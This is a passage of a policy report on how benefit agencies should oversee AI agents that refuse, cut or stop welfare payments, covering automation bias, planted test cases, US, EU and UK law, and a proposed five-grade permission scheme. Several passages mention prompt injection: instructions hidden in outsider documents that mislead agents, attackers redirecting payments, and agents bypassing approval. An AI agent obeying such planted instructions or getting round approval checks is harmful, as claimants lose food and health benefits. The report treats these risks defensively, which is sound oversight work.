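The official needs to see the source documents to catch ordinary mistakes as well as prompt injection. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban ask for this too, and they also want staff to see how the AI weighed each factor and how confident it was. The evidence on such explanations is less encouraging. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and the Dutch police experiment found no effect on trust. An agent's explanation should therefore take up less of the screen than source documents such as the payslip.

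Officials should record a reason for each decision in their own words and name the document that supports it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* notes that people show less automation bias when they have to account for their decisions. Recording a reason is unlikely to work if the agent drafts it and the official only has to click on it. The agency should require a reason for approving as well as for rejecting, to avoid the imbalance in the review proposed for Michigan.

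Officials have to be able to reject the agent's proposals without being penalized. An official who rejects many of them will look slow if managers count completed cases, and expensive if they count savings. The agency should leave both figures out of staff appraisals. It should also let officials stop a whole batch when they see the same fault several times.

Agencies should limit how many cases each official reviews in a day. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance on automated advice. Neither that paper nor the two trials include a figure for how many cases an official can review properly in a day. An agency could set a provisional limit by timing experienced staff as they check cases thoroughly, then lower it if officials start missing more errors. Once officials reach the limit, the remaining cases should wait, and the agency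 should keep paying existing benefits in the meantime.

Planted test cases would show whether officials are catching the agent's errors. The agency would add invented files with known errors to the queue, much as Gosciak and colleagues planted wrong suggestions, and software would stop these files from having any effect. The errors should resemble the agent's real ones, and could be copied from decisions that the agency later reversed. If one case in 50 were a test, an official who handled 45 cases a day would see about 200 tests in a year. With 200 tests, the agency could estimate a catch rate of 50% to within about seven percentage points, compared with about 22 points for 20 tests. The tests would take about 2% of officials' time, equivalent to two of the 100 staff. The agency should also plant files in which the agent is right, because the Los Angeles caseworkers rejected so much good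 advice.

Finally, the agency should track how often each official reverses the agent. A low reversal rate can mean that the agent makes few errors or that nobody is reading the files. In the example of a million decisions, officials who caught half of the errors and made no mistakes of their own would reverse 1.5% of cases, but so would officials who picked 1.5% of cases at random. The agency can use the test cases to tell the two groups apart. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that managers investigate if the reversal rate suddenly drops. They also note that people follow algorithmic advice more readily when it fits a racial bias or stereotype, so the agency should compare reversal rates for different groups of claimants.

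If officials keep missing most of the errors planted to test them, the agency should stop treating their approval as a safeguard. It could give them more time and better evidence, or take the task away from the AI agent.

### Approving a recommendation or deciding first

All these conditions assume that the official sees the agent's recommendation and then accepts or rejects it. The official could instead read the file and record a decision before seeing the recommendation.

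Agudo and colleagues tested whether it matters if people see an AI's assessment before or after making their own judgement. Their participants were 150 members of the public in Spain. Each read witness statements in three invented criminal cases and rated the defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. Half saw the AI assessment before giving their own judgement, and half saw it afterwards. The AI was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third.

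| Result | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement correct when the AI was wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Own judgement correct in both cases where the AI was right | 35.1% | 63.2% |
| Correct when confirming or changing the wrong AI assessment | 43.2% | 34.2% |

Seeing the AI's wrong assessment first made people's judgments much worse. But people who judged first lost most of their advantage once they saw the AI's answer and could change their minds. The remaining gap, 43.2% against 34.2%, was not statistically significant. Only 25 of the 150 people across both groups accepted the AI's wrong assessment, but many others settled on "medium". In a benefit case, similar doubt could lead an official to let a termination through.

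Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite this experiment as evidence that judging first reduces the harm from wrong advice. The experiment showed this for people's first judgement but did not establish it for their final one. Earlier experiments are more favourable to judging first. In one described by Agudo and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial, and those who answered both before and after seeing the algorithm's prediction were the most accurate.

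An agency could keep the benefit of the official's first judgement by sending any disagreement with the agent to a second official, instead of letting the first official quietly revise it. Suppose the agent is wrong in 3% of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and the official in 10%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would disagree in 124 cases, which the second official would decide, and both be wrong in 3, which would go undetected. If the official instead approved the agent's decisions in the ordinary way and caught half of its 30 errors, 15 would get through. The second official would also make some mistakes, and 3 is a low estimate because a misleading document could fool both the agent and the first official.

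Having officials decide cases from the file would cost more. If each decision took 30 minutes and approving a recommendation took ten, 150,000 adverse actions would need about 45 officials instead of 15, not counting the second official's time. The agency would also lose much of the savings it expected from the agent, although the agent could still collect and arrange the documents for the official to read.

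None of these experiments tested agency officials approving an AI agent's proposals to refuse or stop a benefit. The Los Angeles caseworkers did not decide claims, the Colorado staff were writing questions, and Agudo and colleagues studied members of the public judging crimes. None of the studies followed reviewers long enough to show whether they become careless after months of seeing an agent be right. An agency could fill much of this gap by adapting Colorado's design. The same officials would alternate between weeks of approving recommendations and weeks of deciding before they see the recommendation, with planted errors in both. The trial would need to run for at least a year.

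## What the law requires before a benefit is refused or stopped

Few laws specifically require an official to approve a decision to refuse or stop a benefit. In the United States, the Constitution entitles claimants to the chance of a hearing before need-based aid stops, Medicaid rules require the agency to ask them for information first, and SNAP rules reserve certain tasks for public employees. European law restricts automated decisions directly, but with a wide exception for those that national law authorizes.

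### A hearing before welfare stops

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City residents challenged how the city ended their welfare payments. People already checked each termination. A caseworker who doubted that a recipient was still eligible discussed it with them before recommending that aid end, and a supervisor had to agree. The recipient then had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file, and could include a written statement. If that official agreed with the supervisor, payments stopped at once, and the recipient could get a full hearing only afterwards.

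The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that this violated due process, because the recipient could not speak to the deciding official or question the evidence. Many recipients could not write well enough to argue their case on paper, and many disputes depended on whether somebody was telling the truth. Stopping aid during a dispute would deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live".

The city therefore had to offer a hearing before it stopped the money. It had to give the recipient notice with reasons and let her present evidence in person, question witnesses, and bring a lawyer. An impartial official who had not taken part in the original decision had to decide the case based only on the law and the evidence at the hearing, and give reasons.

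In *Goldberg*, New York's procedure failed even though up to three officials approved a termination. An agency could not fix the same fault in an AI agent's terminations by adding an approver. A hearing official also could not rely on a risk score that the claimant had no chance to challenge. But a hearing is required only if the claimant wants one. If an AI agent sends Nadia Brooks an adequate notice and she does not respond, *Goldberg* does not require any person to review her case before the aid ends.

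Justice Hugo Black argued in dissent that agencies would take longer to add people to the rolls if they could not easily remove them. His concern still applies, because new applicants have weaker protection. The Supreme Court noted in *Lyng v. Payne* (1986) that it had never held that applicants have the same constitutional claim as people already receiving a benefit, although several federal appeals courts have protected them. An agency that automates refusals of new claims therefore takes a smaller constitutional risk than one that automates terminations, even if the families need the benefit equally.

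### The three factors in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

George Eldridge received Social Security disability benefits, which depend on medical condition and work history, not on need. In 1972 the state agency sent him a questionnaire, got reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him by letter that it thought his disability had ended. He disputed this in writing, but his payments stopped. He could have had a hearing afterwards, but he argued that *Goldberg* entitled him to one before the payments stopped.

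The Supreme Court rejected his claim in 1976 and set out three factors that courts still use to decide how much procedure due process requires:

- what the person stands to lose
- the risk that the existing procedure will lead to a wrong decision, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

Eldridge lost because disability benefits do not depend on poverty and because the Court thought medical reports were better suited to a decision on paper. But Justice William Brennan pointed out in dissent that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture and were sleeping in one bed.

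The Court also had to deal with conflicting error rates. Depending on the method of counting, the reversal rate at hearings ranged from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of those that claimants had appealed that far. Both figures can be accurate. If 1,000 people lose their benefits, 56 appeal and 33 win, the reversal rate is 3.3% of all terminations and 59% of appeals. An agency that reports only the first figure for its AI agent treats every decision that was not appealed as correct.

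SNAP and Medicaid depend on need, so an agent that ends either of them is closer to *Goldberg* than to *Mathews*. The three factors are still useful for judging what a person's involvement is worth. A safeguard has to reduce errors, and a quick look may do little, as the Los Angeles trial suggests. A phone call could do more. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 terminations, 5% of them wrong, and an official spends half an hour calling each household and catches 60% of the errors:

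- Wrongful terminations prevented: 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 300
- Staff time: 10,000 × 0.5 hours = 5,000 hours
- Cost at $36 an hour: $180,000, or $600 for each family

The average Michigan household on SNAP would lose more than that in two months. Courts do not apply the factors as a formula, but an agency that defends automatic terminations as a way to save money should have to show figures like these. The cost argument is also weaker when an agent is available, because it can collect the documents and prepare the hearing file for much less than a caseworker.

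### What claimants need to know to use a hearing

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban write that due process guarantees notice, an explanation and a hearing before a human officer, but that agencies often don't meet these requirements when they use algorithms. Notices can be too vague for a claimant to know what she has to prove, which makes a hearing little help to her. Hearing officers often defer to the system, or have no other basis for a decision because its output has replaced the earlier criteria.

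*K.W. v. Armstrong* concerned a formula that Idaho used to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order protecting people whose budgets had fallen, because the state's notices did not explain the reductions. The next year the trial judge found the formula so unreliable that using it violated due process. That ruling went further than an Arkansas court's, which was based on the state's failure to give the public proper notice of its algorithm.

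An AI agent can write a clear notice in the claimant's language, which would fix one common defect. But the notice must give the actual reason for the decision, or the claimant may spend the hearing disproving something that did not affect it.

### Medicaid can renew automatically but must ask before it terminates

Medicaid rules treat favorable and unfavorable decisions differently. When the state's existing data confirm that someone still qualifies, a system can renew their coverage and notify them without an official's involvement.

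Federal regulations prohibit a state from refusing, reducing or ending someone's Medicaid on the basis of a data match unless it has first asked her for more information. For most people under 65, the state must send a form filled in with the information it already has and allow at least 30 days for a reply. It must also check whether she qualifies on another ground, such as disability or pregnancy. If her cover ends because she did not return the form, but she then returns it within 90 days, the state must reconsider her case without requiring a new application.

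The state must normally send notice at least 10 days before terminating a benefit, giving the specific reasons and the rule it relies on. If the recipient requests a hearing before the termination date, coverage generally continues until the decision, although the state may try to recover the cost if the recipient loses. However, the state may stop coverage during the appeal if the only issue at the hearing is the law itself. It may also give only five days' notice when it has facts indicating probable fraud, which it should verify through a second source if possible. A risk score gives the state a reason to look for such facts, but it would be a poor substitute for them.

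None of these rules requires an official to approve the termination. The hearing officer must be impartial and must not have been directly involved in the original decision, but she sees only the cases that people appeal. An agent that sent the form, waited 30 days, checked the other grounds and issued a proper notice could therefore end someone's cover without any person deciding to, unless state law required a person to decide. Nominal approval by an official would add no legal protection, because the protection comes from the request for information, the notice and the hearing.

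States will soon make more of these decisions. The tax and spending law of July 2025 requires them to renew many adults' Medicaid coverage every six months instead of every 12, starting in January 2027. Most of these adults qualify through the expansion of Medicaid to people with low incomes. The law also introduces work requirements, and gives a person who appears not to meet them 30 days to show that she does or is exempt. Automatic renewal could spare many people the extra forms. If states also ended coverage automatically, people would have twice as many chances each year to lose it because they didn't open a letter.

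### SNAP reserves some tasks for public staff

The Food and Nutrition Act requires state "merit" staff, public employees hired under civil service rules, to certify households for SNAP. Medicaid's notice and renewal provisions have no such rule. *AI-Powered SNAP Modernization*, a guide from APHSA, the association of state human services agencies, lists the tasks reserved for merit staff as conducting interviews, determining eligibility, and handling appeals, complaints and reported changes that could affect a household's benefits. The guide explains that the federal government has treated bots as non-merit staff, which may not perform these tasks.

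Other workers and software can help. A state that notifies the federal government can use software to scan documents, match data without contacting the household, or tell claimants the status of their case. It also needs explicit federal approval to use software to answer questions about the programme, schedule appointments or screen people for likely eligibility.

This rule requires a person to be involved before the decision is made, but it does not specify how long that person must look at the file or whether they may rely on an agent's recommendation. A merit employee who clicked "approve" on every case might satisfy the staffing requirement without doing any of the expected checking. The separate duty to interview the household is a stronger safeguard because the official must hear the facts from someone other than the agent, but most SNAP terminations between renewals involve no interview.

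### What states must get approved

Under the Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2024), a state must notify the federal government if it uses bots that follow fixed rules and perform tasks already allowed for software or non-merit staff, because these count as a "major change". The state must get approval before it uses AI or any advanced automation outside the listed examples.

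The examples show how states divide the work between bots and staff. In Illinois and New Mexico, bots process periodic reports in which nothing has changed and send the rest to staff. Georgia's bot fills in certain renewal applications and flags mismatches, but a merit worker must review the case and renew the household. Texas automates an adverse action, but only for people who live alone. Its bot compares death records with the eligibility system and, after a perfect match, updates the case and sends a termination notice. The task requires almost no judgement, and anyone wrongly recorded as dead at least receives a notice they can dispute.

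A state that wants to use AI must explain how it will limit bias and how the tool will affect SNAP access, the work of merit staff, security and privacy. It must also describe how it will monitor accuracy and how it will audit the tool's individual actions if someone appeals. The audit is especially important for an agent that chooses its own steps, because the state would have to show which documents the agent read and what it did with them.

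An AI tool can need approval even if it decides nothing. Under the memo, tools that flag case records for review beyond standard processing need approval. Michigan's case-checking tool flags records in this way, and the ACLU has questioned whether it complies with federal guidelines. The memo calls for a request for review and approval, and for a waiver only if the technology would depart from the regulations or the Act. APHSA read it more strictly, as requiring a formal waiver or a demonstration project for every use of AI.

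### Which SNAP rules apply in December 2026

The federal government revised the memo in February 2025. The revised version, the Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), no longer cites President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump had revoked, but keeps the approval requirement and the list of what states must explain. It also has a notice that guidance lacks the force of law unless a statute authorizes it or a contract includes it.

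The merit-staff requirement is in the Act, so it is harder to ignore. In separate guidance, the Food and Nutrition Service warns that states may lose federal reimbursement for reserved tasks they give to other workers. States have had less to lose since October 2026, when the federal share of administrative costs halved. A state that wrongly spent $1 million this way would now risk losing $250,000 instead of $500,000.

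The government is also looking for ways to loosen the rule. In *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026), issued in May, the Food and Nutrition Service (renamed the Food and Nutrition Administration in June) told states that the rule is under review and invited them to propose demonstration projects in which non-merit staff certify claims. The agency can waive parts of the Act for such projects. APHSA notes that they must cost the government nothing extra, include a thorough evaluation, last no more than five years and affect no more than 15% of the population. The invitation is about human workers, but a state could seek a waiver for an AI agent in the same way, and would then also need approval for the AI.

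The farm bill that the House passed in April would change the law to let states use non-merit staff for certification during emergencies, staff shortages or surges in applications, or whenever their payment error rate is 6% or higher, according to APHSA's *2026 Proposed Farm Bill* (2026). Most states exceed that rate, so they would qualify on that condition alone. FRAC (2026) objects that the change would allow private contractors to decide claims, and that the bill would not count their use as a major change, which would exempt states from the existing federal review of such arrangements. The bill prohibits conflicts of interest and explicit incentives to delay or refuse benefits, but FRAC considers these protections nominal.

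Negotiators from both chambers released a compromise bill on 6 December. Henderson (2026) reports in *Farm Bill Deal Delays SNAP Cost Shift to States by Two Years* that the bill would give states with high error rates two more years before they start paying part of SNAP benefits. The article does not mention the staffing change. Until both chambers pass the compromise, a merit employee must decide whether a household qualifies for SNAP, except in an approved demonstration.

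### The White House memo on high-impact AI

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects, including on people's access to government services. A tool whose output is a principal basis for a decision is still high-impact if an official signs the decision.

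Federal agencies had a year to introduce minimum safeguards for such AI. They must test it before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it, and provide human oversight suited to the risk. People affected by a decision should have access to timely human review and an appeal where appropriate. The memo does not require an official to approve every decision in advance, but a reviewer without the training or power to intervene would not meet its requirements.

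The memo binds federal agencies but not states. It would apply if the Social Security Administration used AI to decide disability claims, but not if Michigan used it to decide Nadia's SNAP claim, even though federal money pays for her food. Federal departments can place conditions on states through programme rules, as the SNAP memo tries to do. The Department of Agriculture's 2024 framework for state and local use of AI, which APHSA summarizes, offered recommendations and treated benefit administration and fraud enforcement as uses that could affect people's rights.

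### Article 22 of the GDPR and scores that effectively decide

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing, cutting or reclaiming a benefit clearly has such effects, so in principle a person must be involved before the decision is made.

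For benefits, the most important exception allows EU or national law to authorize automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. Germany's social code, for example, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision when there is no reason for an official to handle the case. The authority must still consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automatic process would miss. If an agent ignored a letter explaining irregular wages, the authority could breach this requirement. Article 22 sets stricter conditions for decisions that use health data, as many decisions on disability claims do.

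The article still applies if an agency just has someone sign off on whatever the software produces. European data protection authorities advise that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal similarly treated Uber's deactivation of several drivers' accounts as automated, because the company had not shown that its staff played more than a symbolic role.

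In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the idea to scores. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender decided. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have to explain the result properly, because SCHUFA would not count as the decision-maker and the lender would not know how the score was calculated.

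The Dutch childcare model fits this reasoning well, since its selection alone stopped a family's payments before an official reviewed the case. The SCHUFA case concerned a private company and a contract, so a court would have to extend the ruling to a score that a benefit agency produces itself. That seems reasonable, since the SCHUFA court interpreted "decision" broadly so that people would not lose protection when one body calculates a score and another acts on it. The extended ruling would also cover an AI agent that only recommends terminations, if officials nearly always agree with it. An agency could defend itself with evidence that officials examine the files and often reach different conclusions from the agent.

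### The AI Act's high-risk class

The EU's AI Act lists AI that public authorities use "to evaluate the eligibility of natural persons for essential public assistance benefits" among its high-risk uses (Nowak, 2026, *AllotNet*). The same entry covers AI used to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. It does not cover a charity that uses such a tool for its own clients, unless the charity acts for a public authority.

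Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and ignore, override or stop it. A separate article requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An official who can only click "approve" would not meet that standard. However, the Act does not require a person to approve each decision, so a system that acts alone could comply if someone supervises it and can stop it. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to the individual decisions.

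The Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover systems that only execute rules written by people, so it probably excludes robodebt's averaging and Michigan's logic trees, even though those programs were among the most damaging. The Act also exempts tools that do narrow or preparatory tasks, such as sorting incoming documents, unless they profile individuals. A fraud risk score would normally count as profiling.

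An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for this class from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Until then, Article 22 and national law provide the main protection in the EU against an agent that stops a benefit.

### The United Kingdom's new rules

In Britain, the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to decide benefit claims on the minister's behalf as long as an official is responsible for operating it. Until recently, the UK's version of Article 22 also generally restricted solely automated decisions, with exceptions like those in the EU.

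The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that restriction, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. Organizations may now use most kinds of data to make significant decisions automatically. They must tell the person about the decision, let her respond and contest it, and have a human intervene if she asks. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, but a benefit agency may be able to meet them if a law authorizes the decision and it serves a substantial public interest.

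A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". The safeguards therefore still apply when a person gives only token approval, but most solely automated decisions are no longer unlawful. Human review happens after the decision and only if the claimant asks for it, so someone who does not understand the letter may never get one. UK ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, and they could use this power to set either a clear standard or a low one. Australia's framework for automated decisions, which is still unwritten, also needs a clear standard.

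### The rules compared

| Rule | Acts covered | When a person must be involved | Is nominal approval enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Goldberg* and *Mathews* (US) | Ending or reducing an existing benefit | At a hearing if the claimant asks, before need-based welfare stops but sometimes afterwards for other benefits | No, an impartial official must hear the claimant |
| Medicaid rules (US) | Renewal, refusal, reduction and termination | At a hearing, with cover usually continuing if the claimant appeals in time | Approval is not required, and does not replace the request for information, notice or hearing |
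| SNAP merit-staff rule (US) | Interviews, eligibility determinations and changes that affect benefits | Before the decision | Possibly, since the rule sets who decides but not how carefully |
| SNAP automation memo (US guidance) | A state's adoption of AI or new automation | Federal officials approve the tool before use | No, approving individual cases does not replace approval of the tool |
| White House memo (US federal agencies only) | High-impact AI | Oversight during use, and review on appeal where appropriate | No |
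| GDPR Article 22 (EU) | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Before the decision, unless an exception applies | No |
| AI Act (EU, from 2 December 2027) | AI that assesses eligibility or grants, cuts or reclaims benefits | Oversight during use, without approval of every case | No, overseers need training and the power to intervene |
| Data (Use and Access) Act (UK) | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | After the decision, if the claimant asks | No, the safeguards still apply |

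## Which actions need a person's approval, and in what form

The law leaves benefit agencies a lot of room to decide what an AI agent may do alone. In 2025, 88% of US states had AI policies, guardrails or ethics requirements, according to NASCIO, but that figure does not show whether those policies would let an agent stop a family's food benefits. *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), by the government officials in the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, states that agents' capabilities are "developing faster than the governance arrangements" they need. Most existing proposals call for people to control consequential actions, but few specify which actions in a benefit claim are consequential.

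### Scales of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role of the agent's user:

1. An **operator** plans the work and makes the decisions, and the agent helps when asked.
2. A **collaborator** shares the work with the agent and can take over at any time.
3. A **consultant** gives advice and feedback while the agent leads.
4. An **approver** steps in only when the agent is stuck or wants to do something consequential.
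5. An **observer** can watch the agent and switch it off, but has no other control.

An agency that promises "human approval" may therefore be describing an agent with the second-highest level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues consider that level ideal for tasks with many low-stakes decisions, but they worry that users may approve actions without thinking. For high-stakes work that needs expertise, they suggest making the user the operator. They also ask how an agent could reliably recognize consequential actions. A benefit agency can avoid that problem by listing those actions in advance.

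The "user" on this scale is whoever gives the agent its task. In a benefit agency, that is usually an official or another program, but the claimant bears most of the harm from a mistake.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, object that the five roles come with no method for choosing among them. In their own method, developed at ExxonMobil, an organization first rates what an agent can do, which sets an upper limit on its autonomy, and then lowers the level until the risk is acceptable. At the lowest level, A1, the agent acts only when a person calls on it; at A2 it gives advice, and at A3 it carries out tasks under supervision. An A4 agent pursues a goal within fixed limits without approval for each step, and an A5 agent runs by itself within a policy. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3. Under this method,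 a more capable model does not automatically get more authority, which is a good principle for benefit agencies too.

Two parts of this method work badly for benefits. At A3, an agent can take reversible actions, such as changing computer code, without approval. Ending Nadia Brooks's SNAP benefits is just as reversible in the agency's database, but her family still misses meals before anyone restores them. The method also limits autonomy to the level of accountability the organization will accept. The agencies behind robodebt and Michigan's fraud findings accepted a great deal, since claimants bore most of the harm.

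### Proposals from governments and civil society

Australia added rules for AI agents to its government technical standard on 4 June 2026 (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026). The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum statements* require agencies to make a person accountable for what each agent decides, design fail-safes, and set requirements for kill switches. However, they only recommend that agencies require approval for high-impact tools and add safeguards to prevent agents from bypassing approval.

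The standard also accepts a person "on the loop", who watches a system run by itself and intervenes when necessary. At robodebt's peak of 20,000 notifications a week, one full-time supervisor would have had less than seven seconds for each. The Digital Transformation Agency also bars agencies from going beyond early experiments until they have confirmed that their data is good enough for the level of autonomy. That requirement might have helped more than a supervisor, because robodebt's annual pay totals would not have met it.

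The United Arab Emirates plans to move half of its federal services and operations to AI agents within two years, according to The Week's *Human-centric AI*. The first agents work in areas such as procurement, tax auditing and customer service, and officials are to keep control of consequential matters. The article suggests stricter limits for welfare in India. Agents would gather evidence and recommend action, but people would review decisions such as cancelling a benefit or denying a pension.

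The Urban Institute's *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026) sets out four principles for agents that non-experts will use: a clear purpose with measures of success, oversight and ownership, reduction of known risks, and an accessible audit trail. A US federal website for agencies that pay cash aid to families presents the playbook as a way to think through "where human review remains essential". Cressman accepts that small teams may not meet every goal at first, and asks them to record the gaps and plan to close them. That is reasonable for an agent that drafts letters, but an agency should close any gap in oversight before giving an agent the power to end benefits.

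For AI agents that help claimants, Propel distinguishes three roles: assisters, who explain programmes and prepare applications; preparers, who are liable for what they submit; and representatives, who act fully in the claimant's place. Since AI agents cannot bear legal liability in the United States, Propel wants them to start as assisters. Claimants should be able to revoke an agent's access without losing control of their case. The liability argument also applies to AI agents used by the benefits agency, because a named official, unlike an AI agent, can be held responsible for wrongly ending someone's benefits.

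The clearest rule for adverse actions comes from humanitarian aid. Nowak proposes that software may build a queue for people to review but "may not reject anyone on its own". But when money is short, a household at the bottom of the queue gets nothing even if nobody rejects it. SNAP pays everyone who qualifies, so being in a queue should only delay a household's benefits, but a long enough delay harms the household as much as getting nothing. Every case that an agent sends to an official therefore needs a deadline.

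### Four tests for each act

Nowak's rule does not cover a request to send Nadia's money to a new account, because changing the account rejects nobody. The five grades proposed here are inferred from the welfare failures, security tests, review experiments and laws, and no agency has adopted them. Someone else could draw some of the lines between grades differently from the same evidence. Four tests determine the grade of each act.

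**Harm and the time needed to undo it.** The agency should count the time until the household has recovered, which can be much longer than the time it takes to correct the record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a formula for weighing harm against the cost of review. If *a* is the share of actions that an agent takes without review, *c* the cost of reviewing one action, *h* the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and *β* how much errors spread through other unreviewed actions, the cost per action is

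*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*).

Total cost is lowest when the share of actions left unreviewed is (*c* − *h*) ÷ (2*βh*), where *c* is the cost of review and *h* is the expected harm. Results below 0 are treated as 0, and results above 1 as 1. If the expected harm exceeds the cost of review, an official should review every action. With the paper's *β* of 1.5, the agent should act entirely alone only if the expected harm is no more than a quarter of the review cost.

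If 5% of an agent's proposed terminations are wrong, and each wrong one costs a family three months of food aid at Michigan's average of $335 a month, the expected harm per proposed termination is 0.05 × $1,005, or about $50. A half-hour call by an official at $36 an hour costs $18, so every proposed termination should get one. If 1% of reminders are wrong and each mistake does $5 of harm, the expected harm per reminder is five cents, so even a five-minute check at $3 would be a waste.

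The formula assumes that review removes all the harm. If the official catches 60% of the errors, the $18 call prevents about $30 of harm. The Los Angeles caseworkers corrected only 18.5% of wrong suggestions. At that rate, the call prevents about $9 of harm, less than it costs, and the agency needs a better way to decide rather than a cheaper check. The formula also gives the wrong answer if the agency counts only its own losses.

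If an action depends on a document that an outsider wrote and the agency cannot confirm, it needs either an independent source or a person's approval, because instructions hidden in such a document can still manipulate some agents (prompt injection).

**Need for judgement.** Approval is suitable when an official can check the relevant facts in a document. If the decision depends on weighing Nadia's account, as it does when deciding whether her brother counts as part of the household, the official should make the decision herself.

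A caseworker's misunderstanding of a payslip affects only that caseworker's files, but an agent's can affect every claimant with the same kind of payslip. The number of people one fault can affect determines how many cases an agent should handle before it has to stop, though it seldom changes who should decide an individual case.

When criteria give different results, the strictest result applies. For example, an official should approve a small change to a record if it rests entirely on a stranger's letter, even though a mistake may do little harm.

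### The five grades

| Grade | What the agent may do | Acts | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Act alone | Reminders, sorting, document requests, drafts | Mistakes are usually cheap to correct, and Colorado's staff edited AI drafts carefully |
| 2 | Act at once, while officials check a random sample and can undo mistakes | Approvals and renewals where independent data and fixed rules agree | Medicaid already renews cover from existing data, and INSS has granted some death pensions within 12 hours |
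| 3 | Prepare the act, which has no effect until a named official approves it | New bank details, cards sent to new addresses, large back payments | Attackers can mislead agents, and stolen payments rarely come back |
| 4 | Collect the evidence, after which an official decides and the claimant gets notice before any loss | Refusal, reduction, suspension, termination, debt | Robodebt, Brazil's automatic refusals, Medicaid's household fault, and the effect of wrong advice on caseworkers |
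| 5 | Gather evidence on both sides, without a recommendation | Fraud findings and penalties | Michigan reversed 85% of findings made by computer and 44% of those that went to an investigator |

The one easily missed risk in **Grade 1** is that sorting can leave an urgent SNAP claim in the ordinary queue. An agent should be free to move a claim up the queue, and each day staff should check the claims it did not mark as urgent.

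**Grade 2** actions need a check between the agent and the official record. CDO Magazine describes public-sector pilots in which the agent proposes a change and fixed rules reject any change that conflicts with law, policy or budget. The agency may not need an agent for the decision. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) recommends that teams first record why something simpler would not be enough. When wage records and fixed rules settle a renewal, a rules program can complete it, and the agent is useful mainly for reading documents and answering questions.

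The sample can be small. If officials thoroughly check 300 random renewals and find no mistakes, the agency can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Checking that many each month, at half an hour each, takes 150 hours, roughly one full-time job. The agency should check new approvals within days, before mistakes grow.

An approval can also hide a partial refusal, as when Brazil's software ignored doubtful work records. An agent should pay the undisputed amount under Grade 2 and send the rest to an official. The merit-staff requirement rules out Grade 2 for SNAP unless the law changes or the federal government approves an exception.

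**Grade 3** works only if waiting does little harm. A delay in changing bank details is usually harmless if the old account stays in use, but back payments are harder because the household has already gone without. Suppose the agency owes a household 12 months of lost benefits at $335 a month, or $4,020. It could pay $335 at once and give an official two working days to approve the other $3,685. An attacker who misled the agent would get at most one month's benefit.

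**Grade 4** begins with a message telling the claimant what is in doubt and what would settle it. The agent can send this message, contact employers and arrange the evidence. The official then reads the file and records a decision before seeing any recommendation. If the agent disagrees, a second official decides. The formal notice gives the official's own reason, and an existing benefit continues through the notice period and a timely appeal. If the claimant owes a debt, no money is taken from her account or next payment until that process is over.

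At **Grade 5**, the agent makes no recommendation. It may report that two records conflict, along with any possible innocent explanation, but it may not score the claimant's honesty or draft an accusation. Whoever the law names, such as a hearing official, makes the finding.

The agency should enforce the grades through permissions, so that an agent cannot bypass them even if a document contains instructions to do so. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a suitable order of checks. Software first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a safe list, and sends everything else to a person, including actions that nobody thought to classify. Without the safe list, people would have to approve every trivial action and would soon click without reading.

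### Limits on bulk actions and a check of the rule

An agent can stay within its grade in every case and still do great damage across thousands of cases, so the agency should introduce each new agent, model or rule in stages. If a fault affects 5% of cases and officials fully review the first 100, the chance that none of them shows the fault is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%. The agency will almost certainly have evidence of the fault after 100 households, whereas robodebt was reaching 20,000 a week.

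After the launch, ordinary software should count what the agent does and pause it at a fixed limit. An agency that normally changes 40 bank accounts a day might set the limit at 80. The software should also count proposed refusals by reason, county and type of worker, because a fault that affects only farm workers may barely change the total. Only an official outside the team that runs the agent should be able to lift a pause, and only after looking at some of the cases.

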